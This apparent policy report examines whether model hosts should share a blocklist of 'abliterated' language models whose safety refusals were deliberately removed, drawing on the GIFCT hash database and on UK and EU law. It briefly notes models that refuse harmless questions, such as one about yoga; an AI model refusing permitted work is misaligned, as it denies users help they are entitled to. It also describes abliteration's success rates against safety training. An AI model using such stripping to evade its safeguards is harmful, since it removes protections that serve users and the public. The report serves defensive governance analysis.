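People also strip models of their safeguards for ordinary reasons. A security tester may want exploit code for a system whose owner has hired them to attack it, and a chat model can't check that they have permission. Novelists and role-players want violent or sexual scenes. Some users are tired of models that refuse harmless questions, such as one about yoga.

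Researchers also need stripped models, because testing a defence against abliteration requires trying to abliterate the defended model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites several such tests. In one, a form of safety training cut the success rate of this kind of attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. In another, refusals fell by at most 10% after abliteration, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models.

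The benefit to lawful users is less clear. The same paper cites an experiment in which deleting one direction raised a model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. A tester would get fewer refusals, but neither a tester nor an attacker would get a much more capable model, which weakens the case for treating every stripped model as dangerous.

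The evidence of malicious use comes from applications on GitHub. 10a Labs classed a quarter as malicious, while reviewers working with Lin and colleagues classed 6% that way. If a host refused every stripped model, it would affect about three other applications for each malicious one by the first estimate and about 15 by the second. Both estimates leave out people who keep their work private, and anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to do so.

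A list keeper could choose among at least four criteria:

| Criterion | What the list keeper has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody removed the refusals on purpose | The edit, or refusal rates before and after | Takes in fiction, research and security tools |
| The refusals are gone and the model is highly capable | The same, plus tests of ability | The cut-off has to move as ordinary models improve |
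| The maker optimised the model for a particular crime | Training data or the maker's own description | Few stripped models would qualify |
| People have used the model to do harm | Reports from police or companies | Comes after the harm |

Thorn and British law use something like the "particular crime" criterion for image models. That criterion would leave out most abliterated text models, because abliteration removes refusals across all subjects. The capability criterion fits the danger better, and it would concentrate the work on large models, which are also the ones people need a host to run. But it would require a second set of tests for each entry, and the list keeper would have to defend a cut-off that no law sets.

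A list keeper could avoid part of the problem by listing a capability score alongside each model's refusal rates and letting hosts decide which models to block. A host that serves schools could then block every model on the list, while one that serves security companies might block only a few.

### Law, terms and licences

A host that refuses a customer needs a reason it can name, and for image generators it can cite section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. "Thing" covers programs, electronic information and services. In August 2026 the section was not yet in force. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

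The section protects a company that stores a user's upload without knowing what it is, provided the company removes it promptly once it finds out. A shared hash list would therefore matter legally for image models, because a company with a confirmed match would struggle to claim it didn't know. The protection covers storage but doesn't mention running the model, so a host that does both might have to rely on a separate defence, that it neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the model was.

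Other rules also concern imagery. The Home Office's police guidance *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, covers new offences involving "nudification" tools. EU negotiators agreed in May to ban AI practices that generate child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images (Gökmen, 2026, *EU nations agree to ban AI applications*). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

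A separate EU deal, which the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced in June, would make it a crime to design, adapt or distribute AI systems for producing child abuse material. It would also punish people who own or distribute instructions for producing such material, including prompts. Some text could fall under that rule, but a stripped chat model that has never written such a prompt probably wouldn't. The deal was still provisional when The Brussels Times reported it in *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*, and national governments would have three years to change their own laws.

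A host would have to rely on its own terms of service to refuse most stripped text models. A private company can generally decline to run lawful software, and it can do so fairly if customers know the rule in advance. The rule should name the property that matters, such as "models whose safety refusals somebody has deliberately removed", because customers would learn very little from a ban on "harmful models". The host should also state how it will treat customers who have a good reason to use a stripped model.

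The base model's licence is a third ground, but it depends on which developer made the model. Google's policy for its Gemma models bans attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the work for any purpose, subject to conditions such as keeping the licence text and marking changed files. Removing the refusals from a model under Apache 2.0 therefore does not breach the licence.

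A host that refused only models in breach of a licence would turn away a stripped Gemma but accept an equally capable stripped model under Apache 2.0, a distinction unrelated to danger. It is also unclear whether the Gemma ban covers abliteration, because a "filter" can mean separate software that screens requests, while abliteration alters refusals that are part of the weights. Developers also change their terms between releases, and a merge can inherit several licences at once. Gorwa and Veale call model platforms' use of licences for moderation creative but potentially unsustainable. A licence breach is best treated as a supporting reason for refusing a model, useful when a developer complains.

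### GIFCT's shared database

The closest precedent for a list that competing companies share, and whose contents are often lawful in some places, comes from counterterrorism. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It is now a non-profit with 39 members, including Anthropic and GitHub, which both joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025.

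A GIFCT member that finds terrorist material on its platform hashes it, checks that it meets GIFCT's criteria, labels it and adds the hash to the database. If another member's system finds a match, that company reviews the content and decides what to do under its own rules. Adding a hash triggers no automatic action anywhere else. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database.

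At the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, or roughly six hashes per item. Nearly 120,000 of the hashes carry the label for one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. A model list that stored a hash for every repackaged copy would grow in the same way.

Members can comment on each other's entries, but only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, nearly all of which agreed with the entry. Nobody had commented on the other 2.35 million or so, whereas at least two IWF analysts assess each picture before the IWF lists it. Members can also withdraw hashes, for example after a review or because they no longer keep the original content. Once the original is gone, nobody can check whether the entry was right.

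Companies run GIFCT. According to its *Governance*, the Operating Board consists of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two members that the others elect each year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats in 2026. An Independent Advisory Committee advises the board. The committee's rules call for a majority from civil society and a chair from outside government, but its published member list has six governments, the EU and a UN body alongside three civil society members, not counting the chair and vice-chair.

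Sixteen groups, including the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Syrian Archive, objected to parts of this arrangement in a letter to GIFCT's new director (Human Rights Watch, 2020). They feared that small companies would remove every match automatically because they couldn't afford to review each one, and that governments would use their seats on the committee to get lawful speech removed under companies' private rules, with no court involved. They asked for an outside audit and pointed out that nobody can evaluate a database that holds only hashes.

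The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, adds that one wrong classification "echoes across social media platforms". It argues that these errors mainly affect Muslim and Arab communities, because the official lists of terrorist organisations consist mostly of Islamist groups. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, notes that GIFCT's members fund and lead it.

GIFCT has since made changes that address some of these complaints. It publishes its criteria and yearly figures, and it added the elected seats after a human rights assessment recommended them. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, it also worked with START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. Auditing the listed content would still be difficult because members delete their copies when their retention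 periods end.

The worry about automatic removal is stronger for models. A moderator can watch a listed video in a few minutes, but a small host would need the means to test a matched model. Many small hosts would refuse the upload, whatever the list keeper intended.

### Six possible list keepers

| List keeper | Authority | Access to reference weights | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
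| Thorn or the IWF | Strong on child abuse, weak on text models | Would have to collect them | High, though the IWF charges member companies fees | Protect a reputation for accurate lists |
| Each host alone | Its own terms | Has the base models it supports | None from its own sales | Avoid scandal without losing customers |
| An industry consortium | Agreement among members | Members can pool theirs | Limited, if members fund and run it | Share costs and head off regulation |
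| Base model developers | Licences, where they restrict changes | The best, down to the exact version | Low, since the models are their products | Protect their own models, not their rivals' |
| A government AI institute | Public office, but few laws to apply | Public models, and any that developers share | From industry, not from ministers | Reduce serious risks, under political pressure |
| An open catalogue | None | Downloads whatever is public | Depends on the operator | Record everything, harmful or not |

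Child-protection bodies have the most experience running blocklists, and hosts already trust them. The IWF also scales its fees to company size so that small firms can join. But stripped text models fall outside these bodies' work. If the IWF began listing lawful software, some members might start to question its other entries, and its authority depends on hardly anyone doing so.

A single host could start a list immediately. Civitai's internal list shows that this works for one site, though such a list includes only what that site has found. A customer refused by one host can go to another, and a host has a strong incentive to relax its rule when a large customer complains.

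The list would need developers to identify their official releases, because only they can do so with certainty and edit matching fails badly when the host subtracts the wrong files. But developers are poor judges of other people's derivatives. A developer could list a critic's model or a competitor's product built on its weights. It could also prefer a short list, because every entry publicly shows how easily the developer's safety training was removed.

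A government institute could bring testing skill and public money. But it would also be telling private companies which lawful programs to refuse, which is close to what the letter-writers feared from governments in GIFCT. The operator of the existing open catalogue of abliterated models set out to track a market and has no process for deciding whether an entry is fair.

Several organisations could share the work, each doing the part that suits it best. Developers would publish signed hashes of every official version, and open catalogues would supply candidate models. A non-profit with a board that no group of companies controls would test those models and maintain the entries, and each host would decide what to do with a match. The non-profit would need a modest staff. If two people each spent an hour on each of the 338 new originals a month, testing would take about 676 hours a month, or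 between four and five full-time jobs, not counting appeals.

### Publishing, checking and correcting the list

A public list would let customers, makers and journalists see what hosts refuse. It could also help people find stripped models, though a bare list of names would add little to what their makers already advertise.

The evidence attached to each entry is dangerous because it would help people find stripped models that work. Many labels are wrong, and some stripped models produce gibberish, so a list with refusal rates, capability scores and a check for garbled answers would be the best available guide to the working ones. Careful upkeep would keep improving that guide.

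Publishing only the hashes wouldn't stop people from using the list to find the models, because anyone could link the hashes to download pages, as the archivists of the Civitai models did. Keeping the list completely secret doesn't work either, because a customer can find out whether a file is on it by uploading the file to a host.

The list keeper could show different information to different audiences. The public would see the criteria, the number of entries for each base model, and the numbers added, corrected and removed. Hosts would get the hashes and fingerprints. A customer whose upload matched an entry would get the full evidence for that entry, and an auditor would see everything.

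Hosts could check files against the list through a lookup service, sending in one hash at a time. This would prevent bulk downloads and let the list keeper automatically flag unusual behaviour, two safeguards that the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) suggests for hash databases in general. But it would also show the list keeper what each host's customers import. A bare hash of an unknown file discloses almost nothing, but an edit fingerprint reveals something about a customer's private model. Hosts would therefore have good reason to look up hashes remotely and compare edit fingerprints on their own machines.

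An audit would be easier here than for GIFCT. Police and courts control abuse images, and privacy rules limit how long companies can keep terrorist videos, but the list keeper could generally store stripped text models lawfully. If the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted were all 8-billion-parameter models at 16 bits per weight, they would fill about 56 terabytes. Auditors could pick entries at random and repeat the tests. If 1% of entries were wrong, the chance of finding no error among 300 would be

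$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so a clean sample of that size would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one entry in a hundred is wrong.

Appeals need two levels. The host can decide whether its customer's model matches an entry and whether to make an exception. Only the list keeper can remove a faulty entry for everyone, and someone other than the person who approved the entry should make that decision. GIFCT requires its members to take appeals from their users, but it describes hashes leaving the database only through members' decisions, so a user has no obvious way to challenge the hash itself. A model list should let makers and customers appeal directly to the list keeper. Hosts would also have to fetch corrections promptly, daily if possible, and tell any customer they had refused because of a faulty entry.

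Edit fingerprints should also expire, but exact hashes can stay. Each fingerprint adds another chance of a false match, and an old stripped model may be less capable than ordinary models that a customer could use instead. The list keeper could delete fingerprints after two years unless someone renewed them. At 338 new originals a month, the list would level off at about 8,100 fingerprints if none were renewed. Renewing every one would add 338 reviews a month, equal to the number of new entries, so the list keeper would want to renew only fingerprints that hosts had recently matched or whose models still outperformed ordinary ones.

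Researchers need a way to use listed models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* published the edited models that its selection rule picked, except for five based on Gemma 2 27B. Those models meet the broad criterion for listing, although they were made to measure how well safety training holds up. A host could let verified researchers run listed models in accounts that can't serve the public. Britain's act on child abuse image generators takes a similar approach, as it comes with a power for ministers to let approved organisations hold such models for purposes like testing.

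### Uneven moderation and lists that grow

Model platforms have a short and inconsistent record of deciding what to remove. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the 4chan model when its staff blocked it in 2022. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale conclude that platforms in this field have regulated themselves without clear guidance from law or policy.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder who took one down said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind the model, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether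 the company was enforcing its rules selectively. The timing doesn't prove that it was, since users may have reported only the Xi models.

The site later erred in the other direction when it failed to remove thousands of models of real people that users had copied from Civitai. A shared list could make such decisions more consistent, because an entry would apply to every copy wherever it appeared. It could also spread one company's inconsistent decision to every other host.

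In September 2026 Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*. An open site can still ban particular kinds of model, so Nvidia could keep its promise and still remove stripped ones. Any list that drew most of its candidates from Hugging Face would depend on which models Nvidia allows to stay up.

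A list that starts with a narrow purpose tends to acquire others. GIFCT's database began with images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list. In 2019, after the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT added material by attackers who filmed their violence. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) added attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications and certain web addresses. GIFCT has planned discussions for 2026 on audio and on sharing more web addresses. Expanding a list isn't always an abuse, and GIFCT presents its wider criteria partly as a remedy for the bias towards Islamist groups that critics complained about.

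About 92% of the hashes carry a label for a type of behaviour, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Deciding whether a video glorifies an attack or reports on it takes more judgement than checking whether a group is on a UN list, although some of the hashes may meet both tests.

A model list could grow in similar steps. It might begin with abliterated chat models and then add role-play models, then base models that never had refusals, which Lin and colleagues already count as uncensored. The list could also become political without any change to the wording of its criteria. Someone who retrains a Chinese model to answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square has deliberately removed refusals, so a literal reading of the broad criterion would put that model on the list.

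The list keeper can guard against this by naming the subjects that count, such as weapons, malware and child abuse, and testing refusals only on those. It can also keep a separate list for each purpose, so that a host that signs up to refuse models stripped for malware doesn't start refusing models stripped for erotic fiction because the criteria changed. Each host would then have to choose whether to adopt the list for any new purpose.
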